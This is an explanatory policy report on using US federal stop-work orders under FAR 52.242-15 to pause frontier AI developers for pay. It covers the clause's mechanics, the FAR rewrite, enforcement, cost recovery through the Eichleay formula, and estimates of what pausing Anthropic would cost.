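# Government stop-work orders as a paid way to pause AI developers

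## What is a stop-work order, and how could it pause AI development?

A stop-work order is a written order from a US federal agency that halts all or part of a contractor's work for it. The power comes from a standard contract clause, *52.242-15 Stop-Work Order* (1989), in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most US federal purchasing. The contracting officer, the official with authority to sign, change, pause or end a federal contract, may give the order. The stop lasts up to 90 days, or longer if both sides agree. If it delays the work or makes it more expensive, the contracting officer must make an equitable adjustment, which is a change in price, schedule or both to compensate the contractor. The government therefore bears most of the cost of the halt.

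Agencies issue these orders for fairly mundane reasons. FAR *Subpart 42.13*, the guidance for officials that accompanies the clause, lists examples such as an advance in the state of the art, an engineering or production breakthrough, and a realignment of programs. An agency that is paying for one kind of radar when a better one appears may want a few weeks to think before it spends more. Under the guidance, officials should generally use the order only when the government still has a decision to make. Once an agency has decided to end a contract, it must send a termination notice instead. The order therefore gives the government time, which is also what people usually want from a pause in AI development, though the clause was meant for purchasing decisions and an AI pause would concern a danger.

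### How the clause gets into a contract

Contracting officers build most of a federal contract from ready-made clauses in Part 52 of the FAR. Other parts of the FAR specify when each clause belongs in a contract. Often the contract lists only the clause numbers, and readers can look up the full text online.

The stop-work clause is optional. Under the FAR, a contracting officer "may" insert it in contracts for supplies, services or research and development that the agency awards by negotiation rather than by sealed bids. Some other clauses are compulsory. An officer who plans a fixed-price construction contract, for instance, "shall" insert a clause on suspension of work. The difference matters for AI because courts sometimes read a missing compulsory clause into a contract as if the parties had signed it, under what lawyers call the Christian doctrine, after a 1963 case. In slides for contractors,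 the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that in commercial contracts the stop-work clause is optional and the doctrine does not supply it. The government therefore probably cannot rely on the clause if nobody put it in the contract.

The FAR is still being rewritten under an order President Trump gave in April 2025, but the wording of the stop-work clause has not changed so far. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 42*, directed buyers at the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to use a new version of the surrounding guidance, which is shorter and has moved from subpart 42.13 to 42.10. Pentagon contracting officers have used the rewritten part since March 16, 2026, under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 42* (2026).

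These are stopgap instructions, and the permanent rules are arriving in three batches. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2026) announced the first in June. Part 42 is not among the parts listed in Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026). It is also absent from the September batch, which the law firm Wiley analyzed in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Eight of the 12 planned rules were out by then. Anyone who wanted to change the stop-work rules with AI in mind would therefore have had an opening as late as the end of September 2026.

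### Who can give the order

JD Supra's *Pause Patrol* explains that an executive order or White House memo does not directly suspend any contract. Officials with the proper authority, typically contracting officers, have to carry out the policy one contract at a time. Under the codified guidance, someone above the contracting officer must also approve each stop-work order.

This check did not prevent a very broad stop in 2025. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an executive order on foreign aid led to stop-work orders for every contractor of USAID, the US foreign aid agency, except those with limited waivers.

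### Three kinds of agreement

What the government can do to a contractor depends heavily on the kind of agreement the two have signed.

The ordinary procurement contract is the natural setting for a stop-work order. *Other Transaction Agreements*, a set of training slides from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, defines this kind of contract as an instrument whose main purpose is to acquire supplies or services for the government's direct benefit or use. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) applies in full. The government may pay a fixed price or reimburse the contractor's costs, and it has powers that a private customer would not normally get. Tillipman (2026), a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, writes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the government can direct changes to the work and can terminate the contract for convenience, which means ending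 it without any fault by the contractor. The contractor then receives a settlement. Tillipman adds that a contractor who objects must typically keep performing and seek a remedy later, usually money, under the Contract Disputes Act.

A commercial contract is also a FAR contract, but it covers products or services that the vendor also sells to the public, and it uses a shorter set of standard terms. A chatbot subscription is a likely example. Part 12 of the FAR, as rewritten in the government's *FAR Overhaul*, requires agencies to buy commercial products and services when these meet their needs. It favors fixed prices and forbids contracts that reimburse the vendor's costs. Agencies take software under the license the vendor usually gives the public, as far as federal law and their own needs allow. According to SamSearch's *FAR 52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2026), a vendor's plain-English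 summary, changes to a commercial contract require written agreement, so the agency cannot order them on its own.

These rules make it hard to use commercial contracts for a paid pause. An agency that pays a fixed price per user is buying access to a finished model. It can't see the vendor's development costs, and the contract doesn't cover any development work that the agency could stop.

The FAR does not cover other transaction agreements. The name comes from the statutes that let certain agencies enter into transactions "other than" contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. NASA received the first such authority in 1958. *Other Transaction Authority (OTA) Agreements* (Prince, Garland and Turner, 2025) lists 12 agencies and offices that now have it, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The Pentagon uses these agreements for research, prototypes and follow-on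 production. An agreements officer oversees them instead of a contracting officer. They exist largely to attract technology companies that dislike the government's usual paperwork. In April 2025 an executive order directed the Pentagon to plan for a general preference for these agreements.

This freedom also means that few terms are standard. The DARPA slides list the FAR's termination and changes clauses, along with the Contract Disputes Act, among the rules that do not apply. A right to stop work exists only if the parties wrote one into the agreement, and the same may be true of the right to compensation. Prince and colleagues advise companies to state in the agreement that money damages are available for a breach. Their reason is a 2008 appeals court ruling, *Rick's Mushroom Service*, which held that the Court of Federal Claims could not hear a contract claim under a cooperative agreement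 that gave no right to such damages.

On the other hand, the FAR does not stop the parties to an other transaction agreement from writing their own clause, so this kind of agreement may be the easiest place to include a pause for AI. Tillipman notes that press reports suggest many of the Pentagon's AI deals take this form, though the companies do not always say which type of agreement they have.

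### Ceilings, obligations and training runs

Press coverage of a federal AI deal usually leads with the ceiling, which is the most the agreement could be worth. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, a two-year prototype agreement with a ceiling of $200 million. The obligation is the money the government has legally committed so far, and it can be much smaller than the ceiling. The difference is clearest in a blanket purchase agreement, which works like a charge account under which an agency places orders as needs arise. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text, the government owes money only for the orders it places, whatever total the agreement mentions.

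For a paid pause, the amount obligated matters more than the contract ceiling. A developer with a high ceiling but only a few small orders has little contract work to stop, so it could claim little money for stopping.

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They produce a new model through a training run, a long computation in which many thousands of specialized chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. A government customer typically starts using a model after its training run has ended, when the developer is already working on the next one. People who worry about advanced AI mostly want to be able to halt the development of that next model. However, the stop-work clause covers only "the work called for by this contract", and a contract to use today's model may not call for any training.

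### The idea of a paid pause

In the arrangement this report examines, a frontier AI developer agrees in advance, as a term of doing business with the government, that the government may halt some of the developer's AI work for a limited time and will pay for the halt. The agreement could use the FAR clause unchanged. It could also contain a pause clause, written for this purpose, that names the AI work it covers and sets its own time limit.

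No one appears to have published a proposal to use the stop-work clause on AI developers. This report therefore infers the idea's attractions from its design, and no named advocate has had to defend them.

A regulator's order to halt would have a different legal basis from such a pause. Regulators act under a statute, which covers every firm within its terms whether or not the firm consents. A stop-work order under a contract rests on the developer's consent, which makes it harder to challenge but also narrower. Tillipman points out that AI contracts in general bind only the parties who signed them. A developer that sells nothing to the government, or that refuses a stop-work clause, can carry on.

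The two also differ in who bears the loss. A firm that halts on a regulator's order normally absorbs the loss as part of doing business in a regulated industry. Under the stop-work clause, the government pays, at least for the added cost of the contract work. This changes the incentives on both sides, because the developer loses less and the agency has to find the money. The expense might make the agency more careful about ordering a halt, or too reluctant to order one.

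The most obvious attraction of a stop-work order is speed. The contractor must comply as soon as it receives the order, and the clause does not require the agency to hold a hearing or prove that anything is dangerous. The USAID orders suggest that officials can issue a great many stop-work orders at once when the White House wants them to. But those orders applied to existing contracts with work already in progress, and the government may not have such contracts with AI developers.

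Supporters could also say that a paid pause needs no new statute. Agencies can already make contracts, and they can negotiate almost any lawful term in other transaction agreements. Binding regulation looks slow by comparison. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* describes a 2026 executive order on frontier models that provides for voluntary government access to a model for 30 days before release and expressly states that it creates no mandatory licensing or permit requirement. Two days after the order, two members of the House released a 269-page bill with reporting duties for developers that take in more than $500 million a year, but it is only a discussion draft and far from becoming law.

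Tillipman makes the main objection to doing without a statute. She criticizes the wider habit of governing military AI through individual deals, which she calls "regulation by contract", and argues that such deals lack the public deliberation, accountability and staying power of legislation. Her example is OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026. Within days, after a public backlash, the company announced amendments to key terms on social media. Tillipman does not discuss stop-work orders, but if the parties can rewrite limits on surveillance that quickly, they could presumably rewrite a pause clause too. A long or expensive pause might also end up before Congress anyway, because the Anti-Deficiency Act bars agencies from spending more than Congress has provided. Prince and colleagues list that act among the laws that still apply to other transaction agreements.

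The remaining advantage of a stop-work order is that a developer has less reason to resist a pause if it will be compensated. This is plausible for a contractor worried only about paying idle staff for a month, but much less clear for a company competing with other AI developers. The FAR clause covers costs "properly allocable to" the contract, and it is hard to count falling behind a competitor that kept training as one of those costs.

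A developer could also resist earlier, when it decides whether to sign the contract. According to Tillipman, relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic broke down in early 2026 after the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" terms and Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A company that has watched this may wonder whether the government would use its right to stop work only in emergencies or also in the next dispute.

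The government, as the customer, may also not want to pause the work. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy memo, which Tillipman quotes, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Under that policy, a contracting officer could have a good pause clause in the contract but no superior willing to approve its use.

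## How does a stop-work order run, from issue to restart?

Before a contracting officer can issue a stop-work order, a more senior official has to approve it under the tests in FAR 42.1303. The reasons listed there, such as an advance in the state of the art, are only examples, and the contract clause does not require the officer to give a reason. Officials could therefore probably issue an order because an AI model had alarmed them. The state-of-the-art example might even apply if the model were far more capable than expected.

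The approving official should also ask whether the two sides could instead agree to a pause through a supplemental agreement, a contract change that both sign. Generally, an officer should order a stop only if such an agreement is not feasible, so a developer willing to pause its government work might never receive an order. The rule against stopping work that the agency has already decided to terminate protects the contractor from waiting three months to learn that the contract is over.

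All of this is guidance for officials, and the clause does not mention approval. A contractor that receives an order must comply at once and can't safely wait to find out whether the right person approved it.

This process applies only if the contract contains the optional stop-work clause. Contracting officers can use the clause in fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts, but a cost-reimbursement contract needs a variant called Alternate I, which adapts the wording to that payment method.

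### What goes into the order

Under paragraph (a) of FAR 52.242-15, the contracting officer may stop all or part of the work "at any time". The officer must put the order in writing and label it as a stop-work order under this clause. The label distinguishes it from "stop-work orders" under a separate clause on bid protests, which has different rules, and from offhand remarks. A contractor whose program manager tells it to "hold off for now" may not know whether it has to stop or who will pay if it does.

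According to the FAR guidance, the order should describe the work to suspend and tell the contractor what to do about further orders for materials and services. It should also cover subcontracts and suggest other ways to keep costs down. If a company were adapting a language model for an agency, the order might halt the adaptation but let the company keep supporting an earlier version that staff already use. The company would also need to know whether to cancel the computing time it has booked, and what to tell the subcontractor that labels its data.

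The officer should discuss the order with the contractor promptly after issuing it and change it if necessary. This is sensible because the contractor usually knows much better than the agency which tasks are dangerous or expensive to stop halfway.

The contractor must stop at once and take "all reasonable steps" to minimize the costs of the stopped work. This might mean moving staff to other projects, returning rented equipment or postponing deliveries. The next section covers how the government pays the costs that remain.

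The developer's duty to save money during a stop-work order could work against an AI pause. The order covers only work under the contract, so the developer may move its idle engineers and chips to its own projects, and the clause gives it a reason to do so. This lowers the agency's bill, which helps if the agency is reconsidering a purchase. But if the agency is worried about the developer's next model, the order might lead the developer to assign more engineers to that model.

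### Ninety days and three ways out

The 90 days start when the order is delivered to the contractor. Officers may write a shorter period into the clause, but the FAR text has no provision letting them write a longer one. An agency that wanted a standard period of 180 days would need approval to deviate from the FAR.

The officer is supposed to decide what happens next before the order expires. One option is to cancel the order, after which the contractor must resume work. Under the guidance, canceling an order requires the same higher-level approval as issuing one.

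The officer can also terminate the stopped work, either for the government's convenience or, if the contractor has failed to meet its obligations, for default. After a termination for convenience, the settlement must include the reasonable costs that resulted from the stop. Under paragraph (d), the officer must allow those costs even after a termination for default. This is reasonable because the government chose to stop the work, possibly for reasons unrelated to the contractor's failure.

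The third possibility is that the order expires. In principle this should not happen, because paragraph (a) requires the officer to cancel the order or terminate the work within the 90 days. But paragraph (b) still provides for it, stating that the contractor "shall resume work" if the period ends. Expiry requires no approval, although a senior official must approve both issuing and canceling an order.

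If the government does nothing by day 90, the work restarts. This is a good rule for ordinary purchasing because it prevents an indecisive agency from making a contractor wait indefinitely. It is less suitable for a safety pause. Suppose an agency halts work on a model while outside experts test it for dangerous behavior, and the tests take four months. On day 90, the agency has to get the contractor to agree to more time, end the work for good, or let it restart before the results are in.

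The agency can extend a stop-work order only if the contractor agrees, and under the guidance both sides have to sign a contract change. As the deadline approaches, the contractor can refuse, or agree only if the agency settles the costs so far. A developer that feared losing ground to competitors would have reason to refuse.

The clause does not expressly prohibit the officer from issuing a second order on day 91, and the words "at any time" might seem to permit it. But if an officer could issue consecutive 90-day orders indefinitely, the requirement that the parties agree to an extension would mean very little, and a contractor would surely argue this. A new order for a new reason, or for a different part of the work, would be easier to defend.

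Once the stop ends, the contractor has 30 days to assert its right to an equitable adjustment, though the officer may accept a later proposal, up to final payment, if the facts justify it. The contractor must resume work without waiting for the change to the price or schedule. Contractors therefore have good reason to keep careful records from the first day of a stop, including which people and machines stood idle.

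### Other ways to stop or delay federal work

The FAR contains several similar powers. They differ mainly in what triggers them, but their time limits and payment terms also vary.

| Power | When it applies | How long it lasts | What the contractor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-Work Order (52.242-15) | The government orders a stop, usually because it has a decision to make | 90 days, or longer by agreement | More time, more money or both |
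| Suspension of Work (52.242-14) | The government suspends fixed-price construction or architect-engineer work | A reasonable period | Added cost without profit, if the suspension is unreasonable |
| Government Delay of Work (52.242-17) | The contracting officer holds up the work without ordering a stop | Until the delay ends | More time, and added cost without profit |
| Protest After Award (52.233-3) | A competitor challenges the award | Until a decision on the protest, unless the officer cancels sooner | More time, more money or both |
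| Termination for convenience | The government no longer wants the work | Permanently | A settlement |

A Suspension of Work is much cheaper for the government than a stop-work order. Construction contractors must bear the cost of a reasonable suspension, and can claim only when it becomes unreasonable. Under the FAR clause, they must state the amount in writing as soon as practicable after the suspension ends, and no later than final payment. Under a stop-work order, the contractor can recover the added cost of even a short halt.

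The Government Delay of Work clause compensates contractors for delays the agency causes, such as when an official takes two months to approve a design. It does not give the agency power to stop work. Under the FAR guidance, contracting officers may not use the clause to justify an order to stop work, and they must act to end such a delay when they learn of it. The clause is required in fixed-price contracts for noncommercial supplies and optional for services. It does not apply where another clause provides an equitable adjustment for the same delay.

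The Protest After Award clause is the one most similar to the stop-work clause. The officer issues a written order, the contractor halts work and holds down its costs, and the officer later cancels the order or terminates the work. The contractor again has 30 days to ask for an adjustment. But the length of the stop depends on how long the protest takes. The Government Accountability Office, which hears many of these protests, has 100 days to decide one. Federal purchasing therefore already has a paid stop that lasts until a question is resolved, which is closer to what a safety pause would require. However, an agency can't use this clause for an AI safety pause, because the clause requires an actual or likely bid protest.

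Termination for convenience is the simplest of these powers and never requires the contractor's consent, but it is difficult to reverse. An agency that ended a contract during a scare over an AI model might have to negotiate a new one to restart the work, possibly with a company that had moved on to other customers.

### If the contractor ignores the order

The stop-work clause contains no fine or other penalty, so the government has to rely on its other rights under the contract. It can start by refusing to pay for work the contractor did in defiance of the order. On cost-reimbursement contracts, officials can send a notice of intent to disallow costs, a step that the *FAR Overhaul* text lists among normal contract administration tasks.

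The next step is termination for default. Under the usual default clause for fixed-price supplies and services, an officer who objects to this kind of breach first sends a cure notice, which gives the contractor at least ten days to fix it. If the contractor doesn't, the officer may terminate, buy the work elsewhere and charge the contractor for the extra cost. Charging for replacement work is an odd remedy here, because an agency that wanted the work to stop is unlikely to hire another company to do it.

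A default can also hurt a company's chances of winning later contracts. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text, the officer must report a final default termination to a federal database within three calendar days, and the public can generally see the entry. Separately, agencies grade contractors on a five-step scale from "exceptional" to "unsatisfactory", and the grade can take into account whether the contractor was reasonable and cooperative. The company has 14 days to comment, and for most kinds of work officials use the evaluations for three years when they choose among bidders. In serious cases the government can debar the company from new federal contracts, generally for up to three years.

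A contractor that disobeys a stop-work order because it believes the order was improper can still contest a termination for default. If it wins, the default is often converted into a termination for convenience, and the officer must also report the conversion within three days.

These penalties are serious for a company that depends on federal work, but they would matter much less to an AI developer with a small federal contract and a large private business. The clause also gives officials no right to enter a data center to switch off the machines. The government could ask a court to order compliance, but contract disputes usually end in a payment, and a judge might not act within 90 days. The order works best when the contractor wants to stay on good terms with the government.

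### The rules in late 2026

The FAR rewrite has barely changed the rules for stop-work orders. The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the FAR, posted its new Part 42 on September 30, 2025, and took informal comments until November 3, according to the government notice *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025). Wiley explains in *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* that agencies generally had 30 days to adopt each new part through a class deviation, an instruction to use the new text before it becomes a formal rule.

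The new guidance differs very little from the old. Under the old guidance, higher-level approval "shall be" obtained, while under the *FAR Overhaul* text the order "must be approved at a level higher than the contracting officer". The sentence on terminations changed from "shall not be used" to "will not be used". The permitted reasons and the preference for a supplemental agreement are the same, word for word.

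The new text on when to use the clause adds one sentence: "Contracting officers may reduce the 90-day period in the clause, as appropriate." This permission already appeared in the introduction to the clause, so the added sentence changes nothing. The drafters also put the same sentence next to the rule on Suspension of Work. That looks like a mistake, because the Suspension of Work clause has no 90-day period.

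The new numbering is more likely to cause trouble, because an old citation may now lead to text on a different subject. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 42 Crosswalk* shows that subpart 42.13, which used to contain the guidance on stop-work orders, now covers agreements on contractors' future pricing rates. The old 42.1303 is now 42.1003.

The Pentagon adopted the new text in stages. *DoD Issues FAR and DFARS Revolutionary Overhaul Class Deviations* (Nalley and Shire, 2026) lists the instructions issued by February 9. The one for Part 52, which contains the clauses, took effect on February 1, but Part 42 was not yet on the list. The Part 42 instruction followed in March and, according to the Pentagon, stays in force until the Pentagon rescinds it or the permanent rules incorporate it. Nalley and Shire warn that the version that applies to a contract depends on when the agency requested offers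 and made the award. Anyone who wants to know what an agency can do to a particular AI developer should therefore start with the signed contract.

The permanent version of Part 42 was not in the June or September batches and is probably still to come. In *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), Wiley expected the last batch before the end of the year. The earlier notices each allowed 30 days for public comment, and Wiley found that the formal proposals had gone further than the stopgap text. The stop-work guidance could therefore still change, though there is no sign so far that anyone plans to change it.

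The June proposals would change what happens if a stop ends in termination. According to Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* (2026), contractors would have 90 days instead of a year to submit a settlement proposal, with extensions of at most 60 days, and 60 days instead of 120 to list the inventory left over from the work. The proposals would also clarify when officers should send a cure notice and when they should send a show-cause notice, which asks the contractor to explain why the government should not terminate. A change to the standard disputes clause would make it clearer that an agency can insist on continued work whether or not the contractor has filed a claim. This would strengthen the rule that a contractor restarts work when a stop ends and settles any dispute over money afterward.

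The clause also has a small chance of eventually disappearing. The 2025 executive order behind the rewrite called for rules not required by statute to expire after five years, and the stop-work clause does not appear to rest on a statute. However, *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), another Wiley analysis, explains that under the June proposal such clauses would stay in force until the council removed them by a formal rule. OMB describes a review with public input at least every four years, at which people could ask for a stop-work clause better suited to AI.

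### A 90-day stop, day by day

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield AI, has a fixed-price contract to adapt a language model to sort satellite images for a federal agency. The contract includes the standard stop-work clause. On January 4, 2027, a competitor releases a model that seems to do the same job without adaptation.

- January 5, 2027: The agency's program office wants time to compare the two models. The contracting officer asks Larkfield to sign an agreement suspending the work, and Larkfield declines.
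- January 8: A senior official approves a stop-work order.
- January 12 (day 0): The officer delivers the order. Larkfield stops the same day and cancels computing time that it had booked for the following week.
- January 14 (day 2): The two sides discuss the order. The officer changes it so that two engineers can keep the image archive secure.
- March 22 (day 69): The comparison is running late, and the officer asks for another 30 days.
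- March 26 (day 73): Larkfield refuses, because it has promised the same engineers to another customer for the summer.
- April 12 (day 90): The agency still can't decide. The officer should have canceled the order or terminated the work by now but has done neither, and the order expires.
- April 13: Larkfield resumes work.
- April 28: Larkfield asserts its right to an equitable adjustment, two weeks before the 30-day window closes on May 12.
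- June 18: The officer modifies the contract in writing. The price goes up, and the delivery date moves from September 30, 2027, to January 14, 2028, which covers the stop and about two weeks for getting the team back up to speed.

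## What does the government pay for a stop?

To receive an equitable adjustment, a contractor must show that the stop increased its time or costs, and it generally has to assert its right within the 30-day window. A short letter should be enough to assert the right, and the contractor can send detailed figures later.

Under the FAR clause, the added time or cost can arise in "any part of this contract", including tasks the order didn't cover. If an agency stops the labeling of training data and the testing team has nothing to test as a result, the testers' idle time counts too. But the contractor has to show that the stop caused the increase. A company that was already a month behind because its own software didn't work can't bill the agency for that month.

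The government usually pays the difference between what the work reasonably cost and what it would have cost without the stop. A contractor that bid too low will still lose money on the contract, but the stop should not increase the loss. If the two sides can't agree on an amount, the contractor can file a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, and it must certify any claim above $100,000. Interest runs from the day the contracting officer receives the claim.

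### What the contractor can recover

| Item | Can the contractor recover it? |
|---|---|
| Idle staff | Yes, for people it could not reasonably move to other work |
| Equipment and computing | Yes, for what it held for the contract and could not return, cancel or use elsewhere |
| Subcontractors | Yes, for their reasonable charges for stopping, waiting and restarting |
| Higher prices later | Yes, if the postponed work costs more because of the delay |
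| Head-office overhead | Only if it passes a strict test that the courts have developed |
| Profit on the added cost | Probably |
| Interest on loans | Generally not |
| Lost profit on other business | No |

It is uncertain whether a contractor can recover profit for a stop, because the stop-work clause doesn't mention it. The Suspension of Work clause expressly excludes profit, so a contractor can argue that the stop-work clause would also say so if profit were excluded. The version of the stop-work clause for cost-reimbursement contracts also lets the contracting officer adjust the fee, which is the contractor's profit on that kind of contract. An agency might object that an idle company has done no work on which to earn a profit.

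An AI developer's biggest loss would probably be profit on other business. If a stop delays a commercial product that the same team was building, the company may lose much more on the product than on the contract. But the clause covers only the cost of performing the contract, and courts generally treat losses on a contractor's other business as too remote to recover.

### The Eichleay formula

Overhead is the hardest of these items to price. The law firm Cohen Seglias lists accounting and payroll, general insurance, senior managers' salaries, electricity, taxes and depreciation as examples. No single contract causes these costs, but each contract normally helps pay for them. When an agency stops a contract, the contractor stops receiving that money but still has to pay its overhead. Lawyers call the shortfall unabsorbed overhead.

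The Eichleay formula estimates it. The name comes from a contractor whose case the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals decided in 1960. The formula has three steps:

1. Divide the contract's billings by the company's total billings over the life of the contract, and multiply the result by the company's total overhead for that period. This gives the contract's share of overhead.
2. Divide that share by the number of days the contract actually took, including the delay. This gives a daily rate.
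3. Multiply the daily rate by the number of days of delay.

This is rough, since a contract that brings in a tenth of a company's revenue may take up much more or less than a tenth of its managers' time. The formula almost disappeared in the 1980s. Arnold & Porter's *New Life for the Eichleay Formula* (1994) recounts how one contract appeals board rejected it and a judge on that board predicted that the earlier decisions would be "dead letters hereafter". A year later the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most federal contract disputes, reversed the board and brought the formula back.

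### The standby test

The Federal Circuit has since made the formula hard to use. Under *P.J. Dick Incorporated v. Anthony J. Principi* (Michel, 2003), the contractor must show that the government caused a delay, that nothing else was delaying the work at the same time, and that the delay led to extra overhead. This usually means the contract ran past its original end date, though a contractor that finished on time can sometimes recover if it had planned to finish early.

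The contractor must also show that the government kept it on standby, ready to return to full work immediately without knowing when work would resume. The easiest proof is a written order that suspends all the work for an uncertain period and requires the contractor to stay ready. Without one, the contractor has to prove from the circumstances that the delay was indefinite, that it had to be ready to restart at full speed, and that most of the work had stopped.

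Even then, the government can present evidence that the contractor could have taken on replacement work, such as a new contract. The contractor must then prove that this was impractical. Kegler Brown's *Federal Circuit Relaxes Government's Eichleay Burden of Proof* (1998) describes an earlier ruling that made this defense easier by requiring the government to show only that the contractor was able to take other work, whether or not it found any.

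P.J. Dick was building an addition to a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The government issued more than 400 change orders, and the company finished 260 days after the original date. It failed the standby test because it had kept working. Even in the worst delay period, it billed 47% of what it had billed in earlier months, and the court would have overlooked only minor tasks. The company still recovered its overhead because the two sides had agreed during the litigation on daily rates for any delay the government had to pay for. Michel held that this agreement entitled the company to the money without having to meet the standby test.

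Other contractors have failed for similar reasons. In *Melka Marine*, a 1999 case that Michel relied on, the government stopped one type of work and the contractor rearranged its schedule to do another, so it was not on standby. Roads & Bridges' *Dissed disruption* reports that a contractor called Williams lost its overhead claim because it had kept working on the project and had no evidence that the government told it to remain on call. In *The Redland Company, Inc. v. United States of America*, Judge Block (2011) took up another dispute over the standard at the Court of Federal Claims.

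These disputes come mostly from construction, and *P.J. Dick* arose under the Suspension of Work clause, so it is less clear how a court would apply the test to a stop-work order on an AI contract. An order that halts everything closely resembles the written order that makes standby easy to prove, because the contractor must resume work as soon as the order ends. But the government could point to the 90-day limit. According to Michel, a contractor that knows when work will resume is not on standby, and a stop-work order expires on a known date. The contractor would reply that the officer can cancel the order or terminate the work at any time before then, so the contractor knows only the latest date it might have to restart. The contractor probably has the better argument, but relying on it would be risky.

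An order that stops only part of the work would be much weaker support for an overhead claim, since the rest of the contract would still bring in money. Giving the contractor ample time to restart can also weaken the claim. In one case Michel cites, the government gave the contractor three months to bring its workforce back, and the court held that the contractor could not have been on standby.

If the agency ends the contract instead of restarting it, the contractor may not be able to use the formula. In *Nicon, Inc. v. United States*, the majority held that the formula did not apply to a contract that the government had terminated without performance. Judge Newman disagreed, arguing that during a standby neither side knows whether the contract will survive. All the judges accepted that the contractor could try to prove its unabsorbed overhead in another way.

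### A worked example

Suppose an AI company has a $40 million contract with a federal agency that runs for 400 days. Over the same 400 days, the company bills all its customers a total of $400 million and spends $80 million on overhead. The agency stops all work on the contract for 60 days.

The contract accounts for a tenth of the billings, so the formula assigns it a tenth of the overhead, or $8 million. Over 400 days, that is $20,000 a day, or $1.2 million for 60 days. The company also paid $0.6 million to idle staff and $1.0 million for reserved computing time that it could not release. Its claim is therefore $2.8 million, before any profit.

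The claim looks very different if the company moves the staff to its own projects during the stop:

| Item | Staff wait for the restart | Staff move to the company's own projects |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead | $1.2 million | Probably nothing |
| Idle staff | $0.6 million | Nothing |
| Reserved computing | $1.0 million | $1.0 million, or less if the projects can use it |
| Total | $2.8 million | $1.0 million or less |

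If the company moves its engineers to its own projects during the stop, it has no idle staff costs to claim, but its claim for overhead is less certain. Moving the engineers does not by itself defeat that claim, since the Federal Circuit did not want to punish contractors for keeping their costs down. The company could also point out that its own projects are not a new contract. But if it had plenty of useful work for these engineers, it would struggle to prove that it could not have taken on more paying work. And if they were in the middle of a training run when the stop ended, the company might not have been ready to return to the contract at full speed.

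Most frontier AI developers are short of engineers and chips, so they could probably move those assigned to a stopped contract to other work. A stop-work order on a typical AI contract might therefore cost the government little.

The formula also keeps the payment small when the contract is a small part of the business. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. If a federal contract brought in 0.1% of that, the formula would assign it 0.1% of the overhead. Even if the company could count its entire computing bill for the quarter as overhead, it would receive only about $10 million for a stop that lasted the whole quarter.

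### What it would cost to pause a whole developer

A pause in frontier development would be far more expensive, because it would idle the researchers and chips that the developer uses to build its next model. The cost is easiest to estimate for Anthropic, which had to publish its finances before selling shares to the public. It filed its Form S-1 on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The interim accounts are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

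Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investor research firm Sacra. That is about $9.6 billion for 90 days. A pause on development could leave the computing that serves customers running. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that research and development took most of the computing bill in the first half of the year, while serving customers took less than a third. If research takes 50% to 70%, the paused computing would cost roughly $5 billion to $7 billion over 90 days.

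Staff costs are harder to estimate. Anthropic's total operating expenses were $17.5 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Subtracting computing and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations leaves about $5.7 billion for everything else, from researchers' pay to marketing. The estimate below assumes that research accounts for a quarter to a third of that remainder.

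| Cost over 90 days | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Computing for research and development | $4.8 billion to $6.8 billion |
| Research staff and related costs | $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion |
| Total | About $6 billion to $9 billion |

This is the cost of the paused resources, but the actual loss could be much smaller. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. During a pause, it could presumably use some of its research chips to serve customers and let some of the expensive rentals lapse. If the government still paid for every research chip, it would be paying for some that were earning money.

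An auditor checking such a claim would need to know what each chip was doing. Anthropic has begun to publish some of this information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their computing, and the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data.

The cost is also rising quickly. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027. Nearly all of that is for computing and infrastructure, which averages about $17 billion per 90 days, nearly twice the recent rate. Anthropic will owe much of that money whether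 or not the chips are running.

Anthropic could survive a 90-day pause without compensation. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Compensation would mainly make the company more willing to accept the pause.

### Lost competitive position

A developer may fear the delay to its next model more than the idle costs. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) finds that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. A developer whose next model arrives three months late could lose customers to a competitor, and some might never return.

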